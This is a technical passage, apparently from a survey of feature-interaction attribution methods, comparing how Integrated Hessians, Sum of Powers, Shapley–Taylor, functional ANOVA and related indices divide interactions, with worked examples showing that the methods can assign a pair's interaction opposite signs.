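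The justification is that a feature has no effect of its own if it changes nothing while the others are absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, which may make baseline methods unsuitable. A temperature, for example, always has some value.

One possible defense of IH is that its diagonal entry, Γii, measures something other than the effect of feature i acting alone. Janizek and colleagues describe Γii as what remains of feature i's IG value after subtracting its interactions with all other features. IG has already divided the pair's interaction between the two features, so Γii is what remains after that division.

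On this reading, the problem is the name "main effect", which suggests an effect the feature has by itself. But describing Γii as what is left after subtracting interactions is also misleading for x1x2. The 1/4 that IH assigns to Γ11 comes entirely from the interaction, since it disappears when x2 returns to its baseline.

### The rectangle and its diagonal

For a smooth function, integrating the mixed partial derivative connects the pair's synergy to the Hessian.

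1. Hold the first feature at a value s and integrate the mixed partial over the second feature from x2' to x2. This gives the slope in feature 1 at (s, x2) minus the slope at (s, x2').
2. Integrate the result over s from x1' to x1. The first slope gives F(x1, x2) − F(x1', x2), and the second gives F(x1, x2') − F(x1', x2'). Their difference is φ12.

The two integrals cover the rectangle that has the baseline and the input at opposite corners. Measuring each feature's position as a fraction of its change gives

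φ12(x) = Δ1Δ2 ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂²F/∂x1∂x2 (x1' + sΔ1, x2' + tΔ2) ds dt

The synergy is therefore Δ1Δ2 times the average mixed partial over the whole rectangle. IH samples the mixed partial only along the rectangle's diagonal, with weights that add up to 1/2 instead of 1. So even when the mixed partial is constant, IH gives the pair only half of its synergy.

When the mixed partial varies, its values on the diagonal may not reflect the interaction at all. For example, with a zero baseline, F = 2x1³x2 − 3x1²x2² + 2x1x2³ is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 whenever either feature is off, so the synergy of the pair is 1. The mixed partial is 6(x1 − x2)², which is zero on the diagonal and positive everywhere else. IH gives the pair 0 and each feature a main effect of 1/2, the same values it gives for the additive function (x1 + x2)/2.

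Averaging over the rectangle can also hide interactions, so two features can interact even if their synergy is zero at a particular input. For example, the function x1x2(x1 − x2)² is zero at all four corners of the rectangle when the input is (1, 1), so the pair's synergy is zero there, but at (1, 1/2) the synergy is 1/8.

In a model with more than two features, the rectangle for features 1 and 2 lies where all the other features are off. The other features also change along IH's diagonal, so IH's term for the pair includes interactions that involve them too.

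### Averaging over data instead of using one baseline

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) is a decomposition from statistics that usually averages over a data distribution instead of comparing the input with a single baseline. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show that the two approaches use the same alternating sum. They differ only in how they calculate F[S], the output when only the features in S are on:

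- The baseline version sets the other features to fixed baseline values. Its terms are the synergy functions.
- The marginal version averages the output over the values that the other features take in the data, regardless of the values of the features in S.
- The conditional version averages only over values that occur together with the given values of the features in S.

The name comes from the averaged versions, where the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the model's output if the features are independent.

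With correlated features, the three versions can give quite different results. Suppose x1 and x2 follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. At the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the fixed baseline, the terms are:

| Function | Version | Constant | Each feature | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1x2 | Baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1x2 | Marginal | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
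| x1x2 | Conditional | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 | Baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | Conditional | 0 | 1.5 | −1 |

In each row, the constant, the two feature terms and the pair term sum to the output. In the averaged versions, the constant is the average output over the data, so the other terms sum to the difference between the output and that average.

The last row shows a nonzero interaction for an additive function. Knowing that x1 = 1 raises the expected value of x2 to 0.5, so the conditional version assigns 1.5 to feature 1 and, by the same reasoning, 1.5 to feature 2. The pair term of −1 corrects the double counting. A pair term in this version can therefore reflect correlation in the data rather than an interaction in the model.

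Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with four features, one of which had no influence on the target. When the correlation between features was 0.9, the conditional version gave all four features, including the irrelevant one, similarly large individual effects.

Because the alternating sum is linear, the marginal version equals the average of the synergy functions over many baselines drawn from the data. Janizek and colleagues likewise average IH over several training examples when no single baseline is obvious. As the table shows, averaging can give x1x2 non-zero feature terms even though every baseline passes the baseline test. Averaging also requires more computation. The baseline version needs one model evaluation per group, while Fumagalli and colleagues used 512 background samples to estimate the marginal version.

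### Separating main effects by projection

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, propose another data-based decomposition, designed for neural networks. It produces a curve for each feature, showing how the feature's contribution changes with its value, and leaves all interactions in a single residual. The method uses the fact that a network's final layer is usually linear, so its output is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before. To find the curve for feature k:

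1. Standardize the features so that each has a mean of zero. Run a sample of inputs through the network with every feature except k set to zero, and record the activations before the final layer.
2. Run the same inputs with feature k set to zero and the other features at their actual values, and record the activations again.
3. Fit the network's original predictions to both sets of activations together by linear regression. The part of the fit that comes from the first set is the curve for feature k.

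The third step is an oblique projection of the predictions onto the space spanned by the first set of activations, parallel to the space spanned by the second set. It is meant to avoid counting the same contribution twice when the network represents several features with overlapping activations.

The first step uses the same inputs as a single feature's synergy function with the mean as the baseline. The synergy function uses the network's own final-layer weights, whereas NObSP fits new weights to the sample, and this can change which effects count as main effects.

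For example, a network can compute x1x2 as [(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²]/4, using two units that square their inputs. When x2 is zero, both units output x1² and their contributions cancel, so feature 1 has no synergy of its own. If the features have the normal distribution used in the table, x1x2 is correlated with x1², and in a large sample the regression gives feature 1 the curve 0.4(x1² − 1). NObSP can thus attribute part of a pure interaction to single features. In this network, the curve would be flat if the features were uncorrelated.

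Caicedo and colleagues tested how well NObSP recovers known curves. They generated data from |x1| + x2³ + e^x3 + sin(2x4) plus noise, and included a fifth feature that had no effect. The recovered curves explained 98.9% of the variation in the true ones, compared with 96.6% for KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and 92.2% for IG. However, the true function is additive, so the test doesn't show how well NObSP separates main effects from interactions.

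The method can also estimate a pair term by projecting onto two features jointly and subtracting their individual curves. Each pair requires its own projection, so a census data set with 124 encoded features, which Caicedo and colleagues used in their experiments, would need 7,626 projections. They also report that measures based on the size of the residual were difficult to interpret in preliminary experiments.

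### What remains for larger groups

A method that satisfies completeness can't leave interactions in a residual, but a full list of synergies becomes too long to use as the number of features grows. A model with n features has 2^n groups, counting the empty one, which is more than a million for 20 features. Reporting only single features and pairs reduces this to 210 scores, and computing the synergies of these groups takes 211 model evaluations.

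Those 210 synergies may not add up to the change in output. For x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, each individual feature and each pair has a synergy of zero, but the output rises by 1.

Larger groups also matter in trained models. Fumagalli and colleagues divided up the variance in the predictions of a tree-based model of Californian house prices. Median income had almost no effect alone but a strong effect through interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude. Including the larger groups that contain each pair also changed the results for pairs, which indicates interactions among three or more features.

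A complete method that reports only single features and pairs must therefore divide the synergies of larger groups among them. If the method is linear and satisfies the null feature axiom and the baseline test, its score for the pair of features i and j is φij plus the pair's shares of the synergies of larger groups. The baseline test fixes φij but not the shares, so two methods that pass it can still give the same pair different scores.

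## Sharing out interactions among three or more features

The function x1⁴x2x3 equals 1 at (1, 1, 1). With a zero baseline, no single feature or pair has any synergy there, so a method's distribution rule alone determines how much of the 1 each feature and pair gets.

### Why monomials are enough

The theorem by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn that reduces IH to its monomial rule covers other gradient-based methods too. Besides linearity, it requires only that a method's scores for the Taylor polynomials of an analytic function F converge to its scores for F, a property they call continuity. The proof is short:

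1. Each Taylor polynomial is a finite sum of monomials in the differences xi − xi'. The coefficients depend only on the derivatives of F at the baseline.
2. By linearity, the polynomial's score for any group of features is the same weighted sum of the monomials' scores.
3. By continuity, the score of F is the limit of these sums.

This calculation uses only the method's scores for monomials, so two methods that agree on every monomial also agree on F. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the same idea in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) to characterize IG by how it divides a monomial among its features, in proportion to their exponents.

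The theorem doesn't determine which shares to choose. If a rule's shares are never larger than the monomial, the sums converge wherever the Taylor series converges absolutely, so infinitely many rules are available. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention the possibility of softmax weights, which would favor high exponents more strongly.

The proof also requires the Taylor series to converge at the input. The paper assumes this for every analytic function, but being analytic guarantees convergence only near the baseline. For example, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is analytic for every real z, but its Taylor series around zero diverges when |z| is greater than π.

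ReLU networks are not analytic. The function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is zero throughout a region around (0, 0), so every term of its Taylor series there is zero, and the series gives 0 at (1, 1), where the function equals 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest replacing ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows. In this example, the softplus series converges at (1, 1) only if β is below about 1.8. At that value, softplus is still 0.39 above ReLU at z = 0.

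The monomial rules determine IG and IH for more functions than the proof covers, including softplus and sigmoid networks. On any box, polynomials (not necessarily Taylor polynomials) can approximate a function with continuous second derivatives, along with its first and second derivatives, as closely as required. The formulas for IG and IH depend continuously on those derivatives, so their values for the polynomials converge to their values for the function.

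### Sum of Powers

Sum of Powers (SP) is a gradient-based method that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn designed to pass the baseline test. (The conference version of their paper has a different title, *A Unifying Framework to the Analysis of Interaction Methods using Synergy Functions*.) When it reports single features and pairs, SP has two rules:

- A monomial in one or two features goes entirely to its own group.
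- A monomial in s features, where s is more than 2, gives each pair of its features the share (mi + mj)/(|m|(s − 1)) and gives single features nothing.

IG first divides the monomial among the features in proportion to their exponents, so feature i receives a fraction mi/|m| of it. SP then divides each feature's amount equally among the s − 1 pairs that include the feature. Each pair receives a contribution from both of its members, so the formula contains the sum mi + mj.

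For x1⁴x2x3, IG gives 4/6 to feature 1 and 1/6 to each of the others. Each feature's share is split equally between the two pairs it belongs to, so feature 1 contributes 4/12 to each of its pairs, and features 2 and 3 contribute 1/12 to each of theirs. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} receive 5/12 each, and {2, 3} receives 2/12.

SP can also report groups of up to k features. A monomial in k features or fewer goes to its own group, and a larger one gives each group T of exactly k features the share

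(sum of the exponents in T) / (|m| × C(s − 1, k − 1))

where C(s − 1, k − 1) is the number of groups of size k that contain a given feature. With k = 3, the monomial x1²x2x3x4 gives 4/15 to each group of three that includes feature 1 and 3/15 to {2, 3, 4}. With k = 1, SP is the same as IG.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a method top-distributing if it sends every interaction among more than k features to groups of exactly k features. SP is top-distributing, so its main effect for feature i is the change in output when feature i alone switches on, and its pair terms include all interactions among three or more features. A large pair term therefore doesn't prove that the two features interact by themselves. In x1x2x3, SP gives each pair 1/3, although no pair has any effect until the third feature is on. Subtracting the pair's synergy φij, which can be computed from only four model outputs,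 from its SP score shows how much of the score comes from larger groups.

The full definition doesn't use monomials, so SP can also explain models without a useful Taylor series. For a pair of features i and j, SP is the sum of the two directions of Meta-IG, which are the part of i's IG attribution that is due to j and the part of j's that is due to i. Each part is a Shapley value, calculated from IG attributions with different sets of the other features turned on.

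In x1⁴x2x3, feature 1 has an attribution of 4/6 when features 2 and 3 are both on, and zero otherwise. The Shapley value splits this equally between features 2 and 3, so feature 2 accounts for half of it, or 1/3. Likewise, feature 2 has an attribution of 1/6, and feature 1 accounts for half of that, or 1/12. Adding 1/3 and 1/12 gives 5/12, as before.

SP is built from Taylor terms and IG. Its formula contains only the first derivatives inside IG and differences between results with a feature on and off, so it is not simply an integral of the Hessian. For a smooth model with two features, the mixed partial still enters indirectly. When feature 2 switches on, feature 1's attribution changes by Δ1Δ2 times the integral of the mixed partial over half of the rectangle between baseline and input. This half is the triangle where feature 2 has completed less of its change than feature 1. The change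 in feature 2's attribution when feature 1 switches on covers the other triangle, and the two changes add up to the pair's full synergy.

Like Meta-IG, SP can work directly on ReLU networks. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), IG gives each feature 1/2 when both are on and zero when the other is off, so the pair receives 1. But SP needs IG to be defined on every line it uses. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that IG is undefined for max(x1, x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the whole line runs along the kink.

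### The augmented Integrated Hessian

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also repair IH itself. Their augmented Integrated Hessian first gives every one- and two-feature synergy to its own group, subtracts those synergies from the model, and applies IH to what is left:

augmented IH of T = φT(x) + IH of T for the function F − Σ φS

The sum runs over all groups S of at most two features, including the empty group. For a pair, most of the subtracted synergies have no effect, because IH gives the pair nothing from a function that lacks either feature. The formula reduces to

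φij(x) + 2Γij(x) − 2Γij(x with every feature except i and j off)

The last term is the amount IH would assign to the pair for its own two-feature synergy, and φij replaces that amount with the full synergy. For x1x2 at (1, 1), this gives 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1, so the pair receives the whole product.

Augmented IH and SP both pass the baseline test but can still give different values. For F = x1x2 + x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1), both methods give the pair {1, 2} the full value of x1x2, which is 1. Augmented IH adds 2/9 from the three-feature term and SP adds 1/3, so the totals are 11/9 and 4/3.

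For monomials in three or more features, augmented IH keeps IH's shares, so main effects can still be large. In x1⁴x2x3, feature 1 receives a main effect of 16/36, although switching it on alone doesn't change the output. The same objection, applied to a smaller group of features, led to the augmentation. The baseline test doesn't rule out such main effects because, for a method that reports pairs, it covers only interactions of one or two features.

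Augmented IH also loses IH's relationship to IG, in which a feature's main effect plus half of each of its pair terms equals its IG attribution. For x1x2² at (1, 1), IG attributes 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2, but augmented IH assigns the whole output to the pair, so splitting the pair term equally gives each feature 1/2.

### Methods that use only on and off values

SP and IH depend on how the model behaves between the baseline and the input. Other methods use only the outputs with each feature fully on or fully off. These methods can be defined by how they divide synergy functions, just as gradient-based methods can be defined by how they divide monomials. Any model is a finite sum of synergy functions, so a rule for dividing them extends to the whole model by linearity alone, without smoothness or limits. The Shapley value, for example, divides each synergy equally among its features, as Harsanyi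 noticed in 1963.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extend the Shapley value to groups. When their index reports single features and pairs, the main effect of a feature is the change in output when it alone switches on. The pair term for i and j comes from random orderings of all the features:

1. Choose an ordering, and switch on only the features that come before both i and j.
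2. From that starting point, take the output with both i and j also on, subtract the outputs with only one of them added, and add the output with neither. This is the second difference.
3. Average the result over all orderings.

For a pure interaction of s features, the second difference is non-zero only when i and j come last among the s features in the ordering. Each pair is equally likely to come last, so each receives 2/(s(s − 1)) of the interaction. In x1⁴x2x3, each of the three pairs receives 1/3. When Shapley–Taylor attributes to groups of up to k features, it shares each synergy of more than k features equally among the groups of size k inside it, so it is top-distributing, like SP.

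Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that their index is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, completeness, a dummy axiom for features that never interact, and an axiom they call interaction distribution. This last axiom is stronger than the baseline test, because it allows part of a pure interaction to go to a smaller group only if that group has the maximum size k. They acknowledge that the scores for groups of size k then mix interactions of that size with larger ones, and that increasing k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer.

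SP satisfies versions of all these axioms but gives different scores. The uniqueness proof is correct, but it treats the model as a function of on/off features. In that setting, x1⁴x2x3 and x1x2x3 are the same function at (1, 1, 1), and symmetry forces equal shares. With continuous features, the exponent on x1 distinguishes it from x2 and x3, so symmetry no longer forces all three shares to be equal.

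To score a larger group of k features, SP holds one member on and applies the Shapley–Taylor index of order k − 1 to that member's IG attribution. It repeats this for each member and adds the results. This is why SP divides each feature's IG share equally among possible partners.

The on/off counterpart of IH is Recursive Shapley, which applies the Shapley value and then applies it again to the result. Dhamdhere and colleagues mentioned it briefly, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn worked out its properties. Each application splits a pure interaction of s features into s equal shares, so after two applications each main effect is 1/s² of the interaction and each pair term is 2/s². Like IH, the method fails the baseline test, because it gives x1x2 main effects of 1/4 each and a pair term of 1/2. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn augment it in the same way, by assigning one- and two-feature synergies first.

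The methods differ in two ways when they divide an interaction among three or more features:

| | Pairs only | Pairs and single features |
|---|---|---|
| Shares depend on exponents | Sum of Powers | IH and augmented IH |
| Equal shares for groups of the same size | Shapley–Taylor | Recursive Shapley and its augmented version |

### Two indices with different aims

Two other on/off indices don't fit this table, because they were not designed around shares of the output.

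The Shapley interaction index measures how much one feature's Shapley value depends on whether another feature is present. The recursive axiom defines the score for features i and j as i's Shapley value when j is always present minus i's Shapley value when j is absent. Grabisch and Roubens proved that this axiom, together with linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, determines the index, and that the index gives single features their ordinary Shapley values.

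These scores don't sum to the change in output. For x1x2 at (1, 1), each feature scores 1/2 and the pair scores 1, for a total of 2. For a pure interaction of s features, each pair scores 1/(s − 1), which is s/2 times its Shapley–Taylor score. In a product of ten features, the 45 pair scores therefore add up to 5 times the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the index amplifies interactions and can give them seemingly incorrect signs. This is a serious defect if the scores are meant to divide the output, but less serious if they are meant to measure dependence between two features. A later variant, n-Shapley Values, combines the scores so that they sum to the change in output.

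Faith-Shap (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead uses the scores that best predict the model's outputs. The prediction for any set of features is the sum of the scores of all single features and pairs in the set. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a weighted least-squares problem in which the predictions must be exact when all features are off and when all are on. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, the fit is perfect, so Faith-Shap passes the baseline test for pairs.

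For a product of three features at (1, 1, 1), the best fit gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6. The predicted output is then −1/6 with one feature on, 1/6 with two on and 1 with all three, while the true values are 0, 0 and 1. The Shapley–Taylor scores would predict 0, 1/3 and 1, which doubles the total squared error. The negative single-feature scores therefore improve the approximation, even though switching on a feature never lowers this function's output.

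### One monomial, six divisions

The table shows how the methods divide x1⁴x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline. Augmentation changes nothing here, because the monomial has three features.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Pair {1, 2} | Pair {1, 3} | Pair {2, 3} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH, augmented IH | 16/36 | 1/36 | 1/36 | 8/36 | 8/36 | 2/36 | 1 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 2/12 | 1 |
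| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Recursive Shapley | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The score of the pair {2, 3} ranges from 0.06 to 0.5, and feature 1's main effect ranges from −0.17 to 0.44. None of this variation comes from approximation error or different baselines.

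Raising the exponent of x1 widens the gap between IH and SP. For x1¹⁰⁰x2x3, IH attributes 96% of the output to the main effect of feature 1 and 1.9% to the pair {1, 2}, while SP attributes 49.5% to that pair. IH multiplies the two features' exponents, so a low exponent for feature 2 sharply reduces the pair's score, whereas SP adds them, so one high exponent is enough for a large score.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider gradient-based shares more sophisticated than equal ones because they reflect the form of the interaction. But the exponents also depend on how a feature is encoded. Suppose a model multiplies the area of a square plot by two other features. If the first input is the area, the monomial is x1x2x3, and SP gives each pair 1/3. If the first input is the side length, the monomial is x1²x2x3, and SP gives 3/8 to each pair that includes the side length and 1/4 to the remaining pair,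 although the predictions are identical. Shapley–Taylor gives 1/3 to every pair in both cases because the on/off outputs are the same.

The other choice is whether single features should receive a share. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recommend top-distributing methods for finding strong interactions of a particular size and recursive methods for emphasizing interactions of all sizes up to k. They doubt that any one method is best, since different combinations of reasonable axioms lead to different methods.

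### Whether Shapley–Taylor approximates the Integrated Hessian

In their 2026 survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey describe the second-order Shapley–Taylor index as a "coalition-sampling approximation" of the IH integral. If that were right, a user could estimate IH from the model's outputs with features switched on or off, without computing second derivatives.

The survey's running example, x1x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, tests the claim. Shapley–Taylor gives the pair 1, while IH gives it 1/2, or 1/4 as an ordered entry. Two features have only four on/off combinations, and the Shapley–Taylor calculation uses all of them, so more sampling can't remove the difference. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey call IH a continuous analogue of Shapley–Taylor, which is a looser and more defensible description.

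Writing both methods as integrals shows where they part. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that their index is a Taylor expansion with a remainder, applied to the model's multilinear extension. This extension is the polynomial f that matches the model's output at every on/off combination, with 0 for off and 1 for on, and has no exponent above 1. The pair term is the remainder:

2 ∫₀¹ (1 − t) ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (t, …, t) dt

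Applied to the same polynomial, IH gives

2 ∫₀¹ t(−ln t) ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (t, …, t) dt

With the factor of 2 included, the Shapley–Taylor weights integrate to 1 and the IH weights to 1/2. Along the line, Shapley–Taylor gives the most weight to the baseline, where IH gives none.

For a product of s features, each with exponent 1, each pair term is 2/(s(s − 1)) under Shapley–Taylor and 2/s² under IH. The Shapley–Taylor term is twice as large for two features, 1.5 times as large for three, and only 11% larger for ten, so the scores can be close when a model's interactions involve many features with equal exponents. They can still differ widely when the exponents are unequal. For example, in x1⁴x2x3, the Shapley–Taylor term for the pair {2, 3} is six times the IH term.

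Recursive Shapley is a closer on/off counterpart to IH. It gives the same scores that IH gives for the multilinear extension, so the two methods agree on any multilinear model when the baseline is zero and every feature equals 1 at the input. For other models, Recursive Shapley ignores what the model does between the on and off values.

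## How the choice of decomposition changes sign and size

For a single monomial, IH, Sum of Powers (SP) and Shapley–Taylor can give a pair term different sizes but not opposite signs, because each method assigns shares between 0 and 1. A trained network combines many terms, some of which raise the output while others lower it, so two methods that weight those terms differently can give the same pair opposite signs.

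Three small functions show how this happens. For each, the baseline is zero, every input feature equals 1, and the scores can be calculated by hand from the distribution rules.

### Same sign, different size

The exclusive-or formula, F = x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so the terms of any complete method must sum to 0.

At (1, 1) the product term contributes −2. IH gives half of this to the pair and a quarter to each feature, which reduces each feature's own contribution from 1 to 1/2. SP gives the whole −2 to the pair.

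Functional ANOVA needs a data distribution. If the four combinations of the two binary features are equally common, the average output is 1/2. The average is also 1/2 among inputs where feature 1 is on, so feature 1 has no main effect. The same holds for feature 2. The pair term is therefore the whole difference between the output and the average, which is 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 when the output is 0.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair | Sum |
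|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| IH | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| SP | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Functional ANOVA | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The functional ANOVA terms in the last row sum to F(x) minus the average output, not to F(x) − F(x'). Functional ANOVA also gives the pair −1/2 at the baseline (0, 0), so its terms do not change from baseline to input, which is consistent with F(x) − F(x') = 0.

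The three pair terms are all negative, but the largest in magnitude is four times the smallest. The same ratios hold for any function that is the sum of an additive function and a product cx1x2. At (1, 1), the pair term is c under SP, c/2 under IH, and c/4 under functional ANOVA with these data.

The main effects differ more. Switching on feature 1 raises the output by 1 if feature 2 is off and lowers it by 1 if feature 2 is on. SP uses only the first case, which gives a main effect of 1, while functional ANOVA averages the two, which gives 0. As a result, functional ANOVA gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) identical explanations, whereas IH and SP assign only zeros to (0, 0).

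In the exclusive-or network that Janizek and colleagues trained, IH gives main effects of 5.48 and ordered entries of −5.48 at (1, 1), so the pair term is −10.96. These values are 10.96 times those for the formula above. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because IG gives both features zero and each row of the IH table has to sum to the IG value. Each ordered entry must be minus the main effect in its row, whatever the network does elsewhere, so only the size, 5.48, is new information.

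If the network were a multiple of the formula, SP's pair term would be twice −10.96. For other functions, the IH table determines neither the size nor the sign of SP's pair term. For example, adding −2(x1 − x2)⁴ to the formula leaves the IH table unchanged, because the added term and its first and second derivatives are zero along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). But the output with one feature on falls from 1 to −1, so SP now gives each feature −1 and the pair +2, while IH still gives each feature 1/2 and the pair −1.

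In the trained network, the output is high when either feature is on alone, so the synergy is negative. Its size depends on the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which IH doesn't use.

### Opposite signs with two features

The function F = x1x2 − 2x1⁹x2 is zero whenever x1 or x2 is zero, so its value comes entirely from their interaction. At (1, 1) it equals 1 − 2 = −1.

| Method and function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair | Sum |
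|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH for x1x2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| IH for −2x1⁹x2 | −1.62 | −0.02 | −0.36 | −2 |
| IH for F | −1.37 | 0.23 | 0.14 | −1 |
| Recursive Shapley for F | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −1 |
| SP, augmented IH and Shapley–Taylor for F | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The negative term is twice as large as the positive one, but IH assigns the pair only 18% of the negative term, compared with 50% of the positive term. It assigns another 81% of the negative term to feature 1 as a main effect. The pair therefore gets a positive score, even though the function consists only of an interaction that lowers the output.

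Replacing the exponent 9 with p shows the credit moving. The output at (1, 1) remains −1, and SP gives the pair −1 in every case, but the IH values change:

| p | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.875 | 0.125 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 9 | −1.37 | 0.23 | 0.14 | −1 |
| 19 | −1.555 | 0.245 | 0.31 | −1 |

IH's pair term is 1/2 − 4p/(p + 1)², which changes sign at p = 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. As p grows, the pair's share of the negative term shrinks towards zero, so the pair term approaches 1/2, the contribution from x1x2.

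The sign reversal in IH comes from applying an attribution method twice with shares that depend on the exponents. Repetition alone does not reverse the sign. Recursive Shapley gives the pair half of any two-feature interaction, as Baniecki and colleagues also calculate, so the sign stays the same.

The mixed partial derivative is 1 − 18x1⁸, which is positive over the first 70% of the line from baseline to input and then falls to −17 at the input. About 84% of IH's weight lies on the positive part, which is just enough to make the total positive. The mixed partial averages −1 over the whole rectangle between baseline and input.

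IH's positive sign reflects real behavior of the model. At (0.5, 0.5), the function equals about 0.25, and both methods give the pair a positive term. If both features increase together, SP's pair term turns negative above 0.92 and IH's above 1.04. The two signs therefore conflict over a fairly narrow range, which contains the input.

However, the IH table is misleading for a user who wants to know what happened at (1, 1). Feature 1 has no effect while feature 2 is off, but the user could conclude from the table that feature 1 lowered the output by 1.37 and that the interaction partly offset this.

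Reading an entry as the part of one feature's importance due to the other does not justify its sign either. IG gives feature 1 −1.3 and feature 2 +0.3, and each attribution is zero when the other feature is off. Meta-IG therefore gives −1.3 in one direction and +0.3 in the other, while IH gives +0.07 in both. For this function, IH gives the pair +0.14 in total and Shapley–Taylor gives it −1, although Sarpong and Commey call IH a continuous analogue of Shapley–Taylor.

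### Opposite signs caused by a third feature

In F = x1x2 − 2.5x1x2x3, every exponent is 1, and the output at (1, 1, 1) is −1.5. Turning on features 1 and 2 together raises the output by 1 when feature 3 is off and lowers it by 1.5 when feature 3 is on. In both cases, turning on only one of them changes nothing.

The second difference for the pair {1, 2} is thus +1 in one context and −1.5 in the other. For this function, every method's score for the pair is a weighted sum of these two numbers:

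| Score | Weight with feature 3 off | Weight with feature 3 on | Pair {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Augmented IH | 7/9 | 2/9 | +0.44 |
| SP and Shapley–Taylor | 2/3 | 1/3 | +0.17 |
| IH | 5/18 | 4/18 | −0.06 |
| Shapley interaction index and second-order Faith-Shap | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.25 |
| Mixed partial at the input | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |

The weights for Shapley–Taylor and the Shapley interaction index come from formulas that Dhamdhere and colleagues give. In a random ordering of the features, Shapley–Taylor counts feature 3 as on only if it comes before both feature 1 and feature 2, which happens a third of the time. The Shapley interaction index treats features 1 and 2 as a single player, so feature 3 comes before that player half of the time. This difference alone changes the interaction value from +0.17 to −0.25.

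For IH, the weights come from the line between baseline and input. The mixed partial, 1 − 2.5x3, falls from +1 at the baseline to −1.5 at the input as feature 3 increases. IH weights the baseline end more heavily, by 5 to 4, but the value at the input is negative and large enough to make the total negative. The two weights sum to 1/2 because IH assigns half of even a constant interaction to the single features.

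*Faith-Shap* gives this pair the same score as the Shapley interaction index, but it finds its scores by choosing those that best fit the model's outputs with features switched on and off. *TT-FSI* (2026) presents a faster way to compute Faith-Shap and uses a formula that splits each score into a Möbius term and a correction. Here the Möbius term is the pair's synergy, +1, and the correction for the three-way interaction is −1.25.

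The remaining scores show where each method puts the rest of the output. The table rounds the entries but computes the totals from exact values:

| Method | Features 1 and 2, each | Feature 3 | Pair {1, 2} | Pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3}, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.06 | −0.56 | −1.5 |
| Augmented IH | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.44 | −0.56 | −1.5 |
| SP and Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.83 | −1.5 |
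| Shapley interaction index | −0.33 | −0.83 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −4.25 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −1.5 |

The synergies also sum to −1.5, but only if the three-way term is included. The pair {1, 2} contributes +1 and the group of three contributes −2.5.

With a coefficient of 2.5, the methods give scores with different signs. If we replace 2.5 with a general coefficient c, all the scores are positive when c is below 1. The mixed partial at the input turns negative when c exceeds 1, the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap when it exceeds 2, IH at 2.25, SP and Shapley–Taylor at 3, and augmented IH at 4.5. Only the synergy stays positive, at +1 for every c.

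Completeness doesn't determine an interaction's sign or size. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that Shapley–Taylor remains complete if the orderings of the features have unequal probabilities. In this function, if feature 3 comes first with probability q, the pair {1, 2} receives 1 − 2.5q, which ranges from +1 to −1.5 and is negative when q exceeds 0.4. The other two pairs change to compensate, so the total is always −1.5. Shapley–Taylor gives +0.17 because it treats all orderings as equally likely, which is how it satisfies symmetry.

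### When the methods must agree

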